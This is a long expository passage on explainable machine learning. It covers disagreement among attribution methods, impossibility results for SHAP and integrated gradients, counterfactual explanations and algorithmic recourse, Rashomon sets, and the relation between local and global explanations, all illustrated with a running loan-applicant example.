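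*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making this kind of comparison routinely for every interpretability method. When it applied a formal version to probing, which looks for information inside a network, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank substantially. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

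### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution tools. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

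The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input. They used four datasets, two of tabular data, one of news articles and one of photographs. When they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important to a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of those words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

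Some of these explanations disagree even though each is correct, because they measure different things. Ana's gradient ranks the guarantor first, because getting one would change her score more than changing her income or debt by a thousand euros would. Her Shapley values, computed against the baseline without a guarantor, rank it last. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, whereas the other pair also takes the feature's value into account. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions.

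In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants often chose a method for its reputation or because its output matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but people who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are less likely to discover that a model is doing something unexpected.

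Attributions also vary when the method stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact values of a feature with ranges, as a lender might replace an applicant's age with an age group, and kept the prediction model fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but up to 94% kept their class and had a large change in SHAP values. Rerunning LIME with different random samples changed the ranking of features more than the switch to ranges did. The study did not test whether differences of this size would affect anyone's decision.

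*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead kept SHAP fixed and compared different types of model that made the same predictions. The attributions still differed, perhaps correctly, since the models may use different features. An attribution describes one particular model, so a lender that retrains its model every month may give Ana a different explanation each time for the same refusal.

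This instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and rent carry nearly the same information, and two equally good models rely on them in opposite proportions. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

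An explanation method that is reliable on one model may not be reliable on another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which the saliency method with the most repeatable maps on one network performed differently on another. It also cites a separate benchmark in which all seven saliency methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists.

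### Why attributions do not predict the effect of a change

A feature can have an attribution of zero even when changing it would change the decision. Against the baseline without a guarantor, Ana's attribution for the guarantor is zero, but getting one would raise her score from 2 to 6 and win her the loan. This contradicts the common reading of a zero, that changing the feature would do nothing. People also commonly read a positive attribution as a prediction, taking it to mean that more of the feature would raise the output.

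In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this failure is general. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature gets the attribution its curve would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

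The theorems require that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. They also require a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

A model with one feature shows why the result holds. Suppose two lenders score people on income alone. Both give Ana, whose income is 3, a score of 2, and both give a baseline income of 5 a score of 6. Any complete method must then attribute −4 to her income at both lenders. But at one lender the score rises steadily between 3 and 5, while at the other it dips just above 3 before it climbs. Ana therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a small pay rise would raise her score, as it would at the first lender,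 or lower it, as it would at the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a model of this kind exists for every possible attribution and every possible behaviour near the applicant. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether more income would raise or lower the score. Their worst-case chance of being right when it would raise the score, plus their worst-case chance of being right when it would lower it, is therefore at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

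Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained models resemble these worst cases, using five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and changed the features of 20 test cases to measure how the outputs responded. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at finding which direction of change would raise the output and which features mattered near the case. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because those networks were fairly simple. On images, every method was close to guessing.

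They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model to find out. Ana's question about a guarantor takes a single query, but broader questions take more. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, detecting a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Assuming the same limit would not make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable.

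### Narrower uses

The theorems leave room for attributions where the model is simple. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If Ana's value differs from the average, anyone who knows the average can work out the weight, and so the effect of any change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend this idea to other models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the recipient knows that the tree has only a few levels. Gradients become informative if the recipient knows that the output changes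 slowly and smoothly. The standard is modest, since an explanation can meet it by ruling out only a few possibilities. A lender could still make an attribution more useful by publishing such facts about its model.

Günther and colleagues also suggest that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in exploring data or debugging code, where a person can follow up a clue by other means. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example with a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of test messages. LIME gave a lot of weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These counts confirmed the suspicion that LIME had raised, and would have done so even if LIME's weights had been somewhat off.

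Ana has fewer ways to follow up a clue. Suppose the lender tells her that the attributions are −2 for income, −1 for debt and −3 for the guarantor. If it also tells her the method and the baseline, she can conclude that she scored 6 points lower than an applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 2 and a guarantor, and that Shapley's rule assigns half of that gap to the guarantor.

Reducing her debt to 2 would gain Ana 2 points, enough for the loan, rather than the 1 point she might infer from her attributions. The attributions describe the lender's formula, not the behaviour of borrowers, so she cannot infer from them that people with guarantors are more likely to repay. They also do not explain why a score of 2 led to a refusal. If the lender lowered its pass mark from 4 to 2, Ana would get the loan with exactly the same attributions.

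## What can a counterfactual explanation establish?

Ana learns from a counterfactual explanation that a debt of 2 would have got her the loan, whereas she would have had to guess the effect of a smaller debt from her attributions. Anyone who can query the lender's model can confirm this by submitting the altered application. But an income of 4 or a guarantor would also have been enough, so somebody has to choose which of these changes to tell her about.

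### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the choice into an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ana's real data, x′ is a candidate alternative, f is the model and y′ is the output she wants, a score of 4. The squared term penalizes missing that output, and the distance d penalizes departing from her real data. λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. In practice, the search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

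Suppose that only Ana's monthly income may change and that d is the size of the change in thousands of euros. With λ at 0.1, the best solution leaves her income at 3,000 euros, even though her score misses the target. With λ at 1, the search stops at an income of 3,875 euros and a score of 3.75, which is still a refusal. With λ at 100, it stops within two euros of 4,000.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, defines a counterfactual without λ, as the nearest input that gets a different output. This definition suits Ana better because the squared term also penalises scores above 4, which she would accept.

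Both definitions refer to the model only through its outputs, so nobody has to interpret its internals to run the search. Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that follows a network's gradients, which is fast but requires more than the outputs. *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Becker, Burkart and colleagues, 2021) uses only inputs and outputs. Its program divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, tests random points in each box, and then searches neighbouring boxes for a different decision. It becomes impractically slow at around 12 to 15 features.

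The person who receives the explanation doesn't need to understand the model's internals either. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated their method on a tiny network with 941 weights, and even that would be hard to describe to an applicant.

### The choice of distance

Leave the guarantor aside for a moment. In raw units, raising Ana's income from 3 to 4 is a change of 1 and cutting her debt from 4 to 2 is a change of 2, so the nearest counterfactual is the higher income. But a thousand euros of monthly income is harder to come by than a thousand euros of debt is to pay off. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the population:

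d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If the MAD is 0.5 for income and 2 for debt, the income change has a distance of 2 and the debt change a distance of 1, so the counterfactual with the smaller debt is now the nearest.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, an unscaled distance gave an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. The distance above gave an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged.

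The search must also be limited to values that make sense. The dataset coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the nearer result. Ana's case has the same problem, because in raw units the smallest change that gives her a score of exactly 4 is a change of half a guarantor.

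### More requirements, and too many answers

Researchers have since added further requirements. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the most common ones. A counterfactual should be valid (it changes the decision), close to the original case, sparse (it changes few features), actionable (the changes it requires are possible) and plausible (it resembles real cases in the data). Summing absolute differences, as in the formula above, tends to produce sparse counterfactuals. Some methods search only among real past cases to make the counterfactual plausible.

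Becker and colleagues illustrate actionability with an applicant who would get credit if she were five years younger, a change she cannot make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish features that nobody can change, such as race, from those that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, and those that change only as a result of other actions, such as a credit score. A counterfactual with a higher credit score may therefore be plausible, since similar people with better scores exist, even if the applicant cannot carry it out.

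These requirements can conflict, and sometimes no counterfactual meets them all. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* also notes that no clear guidelines exist for measuring anything beyond validity.

More often there are too many counterfactuals. Any income and debt for which 2 × income − debt is at least 4 would get Ana the loan, including an income of 3.5 with a debt of 3. Freiesleben points out that there can even be more than one nearest counterfactual. If the spread of incomes were 1 instead of 0.5, the higher income and the smaller debt would be equally near, and so would every combination of the two changes that brings her score to exactly 4.

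Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on something the person can't change. Becker and colleagues argue that a long list can confuse people and reveal more to anyone who wants to manipulate the system, but that choosing one counterfactual requires some way of ranking them. Whoever ranks them has a good deal of power. For example, a lender that prefers guaranteed loans could tell every applicant about guarantors and never mention debt, without saying anything false.

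### From a different input to an action

**Recourse** is what a person can do to get a different decision from the system. A counterfactual may not provide it, because it only describes a different input, and Ana has to do something to change hers. Suppose she sells the car she commutes in to clear half her debt, then has to take a job closer to home, which lowers her income to 2.5. Her score is now 2 × 2.5 − 2 = 3, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was still true, because it assumed her income would stay at 3.

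*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes a contrastive explanation of a refusal from a "consequential recommendation" on how to improve one's chances. Karimi and colleagues proved that following a counterfactual as a recommendation is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if the features the person changes don't affect any others.

The side effects of a change can also help the applicant. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The counterfactuals would be a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000, with the other amount unchanged. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which qualifies her for the loan.

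Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

min over actions a: cost(a), such that the model approves x after a

To work out "x after a", the researchers use a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds to changes in the others. In a German credit dataset, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man classified as a risky customer meant waiting six years. Under their method, he could instead wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, actions based directly on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Both figures depend on causal equations that the researchers estimated by linear regression, and on a formula for effort that weighs years of waiting against dollars of credit.

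In other cases no action of the suggested kind will work. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the counterfactual is an income of 1.5. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the raise she needs is:

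0.5 / (1 − α)

If she spends half of any raise, she needs a raise of 1 instead of 0.5. If she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

Even a correct causal model can't guarantee the result, because circumstances change between one application and the next. Plečko and colleagues compare this to a student who fails an exam and is advised to attend office hours before the resit. Her sleep and stress may be different then, even though her ability will be much the same.

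Counterfactual advice can also stop working before a person has finished acting on it. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated populations whose circumstances followed a trend, such as inflation. They gave existing methods for generating advice the true causal equations and never retrained the decision model. The advice still failed more often as the trend grew stronger, even when the methods included a safety margin. They also proved that no fixed margin is large enough for every trend and delay.

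Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They considered accurate ones very hard to build, and counterfactuals can be used to check records for errors without them. If Ana owes only 2 and the lender's file lists 4, the counterfactual about her debt shows her that the lender refused her the loan because of this mistake, so she only needs to have the file corrected.

### The same search can fool a model

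An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In one well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle. Wachter and colleagues look for explanations the same way attackers look for adversarial examples, by searching for a small change that flips the output. They call the result of one such attack "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and calculated limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

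A counterfactual about income explains a decision, while a faint pattern of altered pixels explains nothing, even if the mathematics is the same. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) attributes the difference to the meaning of the features, since an applicant knows what income is but single pixels mean nothing to people.

Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. Only an adversarial example has to be misclassified, since it would otherwise be useless for an attack. A program that reads handwritten digits without ever making a mistake would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A search starting from a 3 could find the nearest image that the program reads as a 9, but that image would really be a 9.

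This argument seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help anyone who is running the search.

The formula used to search for counterfactuals does not include the true label, so the search cannot distinguish an explanation from an exploit. Freiesleben gives the example of a woman who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. "With two more pets, the bank would have approved you" would be a true counterfactual about that bank's model, and its developers would want to know it.

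The problem is worst for images. Training data covers almost none of the possible images, so the nearest image with a different label is usually one that the model never learned to handle. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can better describe what makes an image realistic. Tables with a few meaningful columns are safer, although the pets example shows that the problem can occur there too.

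### Becoming a better borrower, or only looking like one

Ana has a brother with no money who is happy to sign as her guarantor. The lender's formula includes whether she has a guarantor but not how much money the guarantor has, so his signature would get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people follow advice like this and the owner then retrains the model. In its example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A degree makes people better programmers, but GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they are already good, and free tools can fake it. If rejected applicants start faking it, the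 retrained model will learn to ignore GitHub, and it will reject the people who followed the advice.

König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice. Counterfactual explanations give the nearest input that flips the decision. Causal recourse gives the easiest action that will probably flip it, taking side effects into account. Improvement-focused recourse gives the easiest action that will probably make the applicant qualified. They simulated applicants who followed each kind of advice, then retrained the model on a mixture of old and new data. In a setting based on real college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactuals or causal recourse dropped by nearly 80%. The rate did not change for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse, in that setting or in any of five artificial ones.

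The size of the drop partly reflects the study's design. König and colleagues made faking a sign of quality easier than acquiring the quality, so the methods that aim only to flip the decision recommended faking it. However, faking is often easier in real life too.

Advice to change a real cause can fail too. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts people with a degree. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to lack independence, which the model can't observe. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them will be qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from the earlier graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile, including graduates whom the old model would have accepted.

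### Models that are equally good

Advice can also expire when nobody has acted on it. The **Rashomon set** contains all the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one, and a lender that retrains may end up with any of them. Suppose this formula predicts repayment as well as the lender's own:

Score = 2 × income − 0.5 × debt × (1 − guarantor) − 1.5

With a pass mark of 4, it also refuses Ana, who scores 2.5. An income of 4 or a guarantor would bring her to 4.5, so either change works under both formulas. A debt of 2 would bring her only to 3.5. If the lender switches formulas while she is paying off her debt, she will have done what the explanation described and still not get the loan.

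Nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile in this respect, because they lie just across the line between refusal and approval, and a small shift of the line is enough to undo them. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look instead for the nearest input that every model in the Rashomon set would approve. For linear models, they approximate the set by an ellipsoid, which reduces the requirement to one inequality:

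(best model's score for x′) − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ pass mark

Here ε is the margin of error that defines the set, and H describes how quickly the error grows as the model's weights move away from their best values. The square root is a safety margin. When the data leave the relevant weights uncertain, this margin is large, and the applicant has to exceed the pass mark by more. The guarantee holds only for models inside the ellipsoid. For neural networks, it covers only changes to the last layer.

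*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows the competing models to be of different types, such as neural networks and decision trees. There may then be no change that gets approval from all of them, either because no input exists that they would all approve or because reaching one would take more change than the person's budget allows. In tests on one artificial and five real datasets, larger budgets generally raised the success rate, but requiring approval from a more diverse set of models could reduce it substantially. Robust advice therefore tends to require more change, and some people will get no usable advice.

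### Reasons, causes and fairness

A counterfactual shows what the model outputs for one alternative input. If that input differs from the original in only one feature, the counterfactual also shows that the decision depended on that feature, given everything else about the person. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values and integrated gradients cannot in general provide this kind of knowledge.

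When a counterfactual changes several features at once, some of the changes may be irrelevant to the model's decision. Freiesleben describes a counterfactual that is close to the applicant, but not the closest, and changes her gender from female to male along with other features. She would naturally conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model ignores it. Undoing each change separately would show which ones mattered.

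A counterfactual also covers only one point. Ana cannot conclude from "an income of 4 would have been enough" that 5 would be too, unless she knows that the lender's score never falls as income rises. She also cannot learn from it how the formula works or why the lender chose it. "You had no guarantor", "you owed too much" and "you earned too little" are equally good explanations of her refusal, each from a different counterfactual.

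Like the other kinds of explanation, a counterfactual describes the model, not causes in the world. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues would have predicted a lower risk for a patient if that patient had a history of asthma, but asthma does not make pneumonia less dangerous.

A counterfactual explanation can provide evidence that a model treats people differently because of their race, but it cannot rule this out. In the law school example, the final counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. Wachter and colleagues take this as proof that the network treated those students differently because of their race, though not necessarily that it broke the law. The counterfactuals for the three white students came from the same network but did not change race, so a white student who concluded from her own explanation that race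 played no part would have been wrong.

Requiring explanations to be actionable makes such bias even harder to see. A rejected applicant to St George's might have learned a great deal from being told that a different surname would have got her an interview. But she could not change the name she was born with, so a tool that offers only actionable changes would have left this out and told her how to improve the rest of her application.

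## Do explanations of single decisions add up to an explanation of the model?

Someone who collected the counterfactuals of all five law students could see that the network used race, but no white student could tell this from his own counterfactual. Practitioners often combine thousands of local explanations to try to learn about the whole model, and what they learn depends on how they combine them.

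### Averaging SHAP values

The usual method is to calculate SHAP values for every applicant, drop the minus signs and take the average:

Importance of feature i = (1/N) × Σ |φᵢ(applicant)|

If the signs were kept, positive and negative values would cancel out. Half of the lender's applicants have a guarantor, and the guarantor feature gets +2 on average for them and −2 for the rest. The plain average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 2. Because it drops the signs, the average of the absolute values, like permutation importance, doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

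The average also mixes the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. Suppose the lender brings back its village rule, but now deducts 10 points from applicants who come from the village, and one applicant in a thousand does. The village feature gets an importance of 0.02, a hundredth of the guarantor's, although for those applicants it usually outweighs everything else in the application.

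Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, suggested plotting one dot per person instead of one bar per feature. They did this for a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans from 79 features. Many medical test results had low average importance but sharply raised the predicted risk for a few people, who formed a long tail on the plot. The tails all pointed towards higher risk, because an extreme test result can greatly shorten a life but rarely lengthens one.

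Analysts also use low average SHAP values to decide which features to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the average can be exactly zero for a feature that clearly changes the model's output. This can happen because the model's outputs for the impossible cases that SHAP creates can cancel the feature's effect on real ones. The paper's example was built to have this property, so it does not show how often trained models behave this way.

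Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. If a feature's average is still close to zero, the analyst can safely drop it. The shuffling is meant to produce impossible cases, like Hooker and Mentch's pregnant men, because the cancelling depends on the model's outputs for such cases.

### Dividing up the model's accuracy

A feature can move a model's outputs a long way and make them worse. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, therefore proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which divides up the model's accuracy instead of its outputs. It gives each set S of features a value:

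v(S) = error when always predicting the average − error when using only the features in S

Shapley's rule then divides the total reduction in error among the features. If having a guarantor were unrelated to repayment, the guarantor feature's average absolute SHAP value would still be 2, but its SAGE value would be negative.

SAGE values are exactly the average of the SHAP values for the error on each case, so in this sense local explanations do add up to a global one. In practice, estimating SAGE directly is much faster. Covert and colleagues found that going through the individual cases took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

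Explaining errors is useful for finding faults in a system already in use. Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data for a model that predicted the length of hospital procedures. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but it visibly changed the share of the error due to the room feature.

SAGE's advantage over simpler measures can be small. To test several measures, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and checked whether the total importance of each subset predicted its model's performance. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. On images of handwritten digits, both correlations were about 0.49.

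A high SAGE value alone is also not a reason to keep a feature, as Sarpong and Commey warn. In exact SAGE, for example, two identical columns get equal values, even though one of them is redundant.

### Clever Hans

Averaging works especially badly for images, because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. Its heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its relevance to the output, highlight the wheelhouse of one ship and the sails or bow of another. The average heatmap highlights the centre of the image.

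"Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn" is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar behaviour in an older type of image classifier, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses well, but its heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's confidence in the label "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a neural network trained for the same task.

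Finding this by looking at heatmaps one at a time was slow, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis. A program computes a heatmap for each image, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones together. It also measures how clearly the groups are separated, and a person then looks at the groups that stand out. For the older classifier's horse images, this produced four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

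The method also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network could process only square photographs, so the software filled in the missing borders. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 object classes by eye and missed this. When they changed how the software filled in borders, the network's outputs changed strongly.

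Grouping separates strategies that an average would blend, but it misses those too rare to form a group. Sampling can also miss a strategy. A random sample of ten horse photographs would include none with the source tag about 11% of the time. For the lender's village rule, a random sample of 1,000 applicants would include no villagers about 37% of the time.

### Reasons without exceptions

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved how local and global explanations are related by using conditions that must hold for every possible input instead of averages and samples.

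A set of features is a **local sufficient reason** for a decision if keeping those features as they are guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. A set is a **local contrastive reason** if changing only those features can flip the decision. In symbols, for a model f, an input x and a set S:

Sufficient: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z

Contrastive: f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for some z

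Here f is the lender's decision, not the score, and the village rule is left aside for now. Ana could get the loan with a higher income, a smaller debt or a guarantor, so each of her three features is a contrastive reason by itself. With any two of them fixed, changing the third could still flip the decision, so only all three together are a sufficient reason for her refusal. An applicant with an income of 1 can score at most 2, and the lender refuses him whatever his debt and whether or not he has a guarantor, so his income alone is a sufficient reason.

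A feature is **necessary** for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason or, equivalently, if changing it alone could flip the decision. All three features are necessary for Ana's refusal. A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped without making it insufficient, and a feature is **redundant** if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. Debt and guarantor are redundant for the applicant with an income of 1.

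The global versions require the same condition to hold for every possible applicant. Income is a global contrastive reason for the lender's model, since anyone would get the loan with a high enough income and be refused it with an income of zero. Debt and guarantor together are not one, because changing them would not change the decision for the applicant with an income of 1.

### How local reasons combine

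Bassan and colleagues proved that a global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason, for every possible input. The smallest set of features that does this is the smallest global sufficient reason. The same holds with "sufficient" and "contrastive" exchanged. This relationship, called duality, means that local reasons determine the global ones exactly, through overlap instead of averaging.

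Bassan and colleagues give an example with six numbered features. If the local contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, then {2, 4} is a hitting set, meaning that it overlaps all three. No single feature appears in all three. These sets could not be the complete list for a real model, because {1, 4} and {2, 5} also overlap all of them, and the paper proves that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason.

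There is only one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together flips a decision. If the changes are made one at a time, the decision must flip at one of the steps, so for some input, changing one feature alone flips the decision. Every global sufficient reason must contain that feature. The minimal one is therefore the list of features that can each flip some decision by themselves.

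A single decision can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. For example, a model might have ten yes-or-no features and approve anyone with at least five yeses. If an applicant has ten yeses, any five of them guarantee approval, so the decision has 252 minimal sufficient reasons. The model has only one global sufficient reason, which is the set of all ten features.

Ana's case alone proves that all three of the lender's features belong on its global list. In general, a sample of local explanations can prove that a feature belongs on the list but can't rule one out, because that feature might matter for the next applicant. The list also doesn't show how the model uses each feature. The lender's alternative formula, which gave debt half the weight, has the same list.

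### Which reasons are hard to find

Bassan and colleagues then asked how quickly a computer can find such reasons in three types of model with yes-or-no features. In this table, "easy" means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" problems (NP-complete or coNP-complete) have no such algorithm if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Problems in the "very hard" classes would probably remain difficult even with an instant solver for the hard ones.

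| Task | Linear model, local | Linear model, global | Decision tree, local | Decision tree, global | Neural network, local | Neural network, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | easy | hard | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | easy | hard | hard | easy | very hard | hard |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | hard | hard | hard | easy | very hard | hard |
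| Check whether a feature is necessary | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Calculate how often fixing a set preserves the decision | very hard | very hard | easy | easy | very hard | very hard |

For linear models, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find locally than globally, while for trees and neural networks it is easier to find globally. In a linear model, each feature can change a given applicant's score by at most a known amount. An algorithm can therefore fix the most influential features first and stop when the rest can no longer change the decision. A global set has to work for every applicant, including any whose score falls just beside the pass mark. Looking for such an applicant is like checking whether some of the numbers on a long list add up to a given total, which is a well-known hard problem.

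For a tree, the global check only requires comparing pairs of leaves, the endpoints where the tree gives its answers. A set of features is insufficient if two leaves with different answers are compatible with the same values of those features. A tree with 100 leaves has 4,950 pairs. There is only one minimal global set, so an algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and discarding unneeded ones in any order. To explain a single decision, it may have to search through an enormous number of minimal sets to find the smallest.

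These results are about the worst case, and a particular model may be much easier to analyse. The lender's three features have only eight subsets, which anyone can check by hand. For larger models, researchers use specialised solvers. Finding a neural network's smallest global set takes about one call to a verification program per feature, though each call may be slow.

The results also don't measure how well people understand a model. The smallest local reason in a decision tree is hard to compute, but anyone can follow an applicant's path through the tree, and the features along that path are already a sufficient reason, though perhaps not the shortest. A global reason that is easy to compute may list nearly every feature. The definitions also count impossible applicants, such as pregnant men, so a feature could be on the list only because it affects the model's decisions about them.

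### Additive models and ensembles

Even models that people consider readable can be hard to explain in this formal sense. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds that, for generalised additive models, the smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons for a decision are easy to find if each feature can take only a few listed values. If features vary continuously, these reasons are still easy to find when the model uses traditional smooth curves, but not when a neural network or a set of boosted trees produces each curve.

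SHAP values for a smooth additive model are easy to compute for a numerical score but very hard to compute for a yes-or-no decision, because once a cutoff is applied, the output is no longer a sum of separate feature effects. A lender with such a model could quickly explain an applicant's score, but perhaps not the refusal itself. Bassan and colleagues suggest grouping feature values into ranges and rounding the model's coefficients. This can make the calculation feasible, but grouping can also change the SHAP values.

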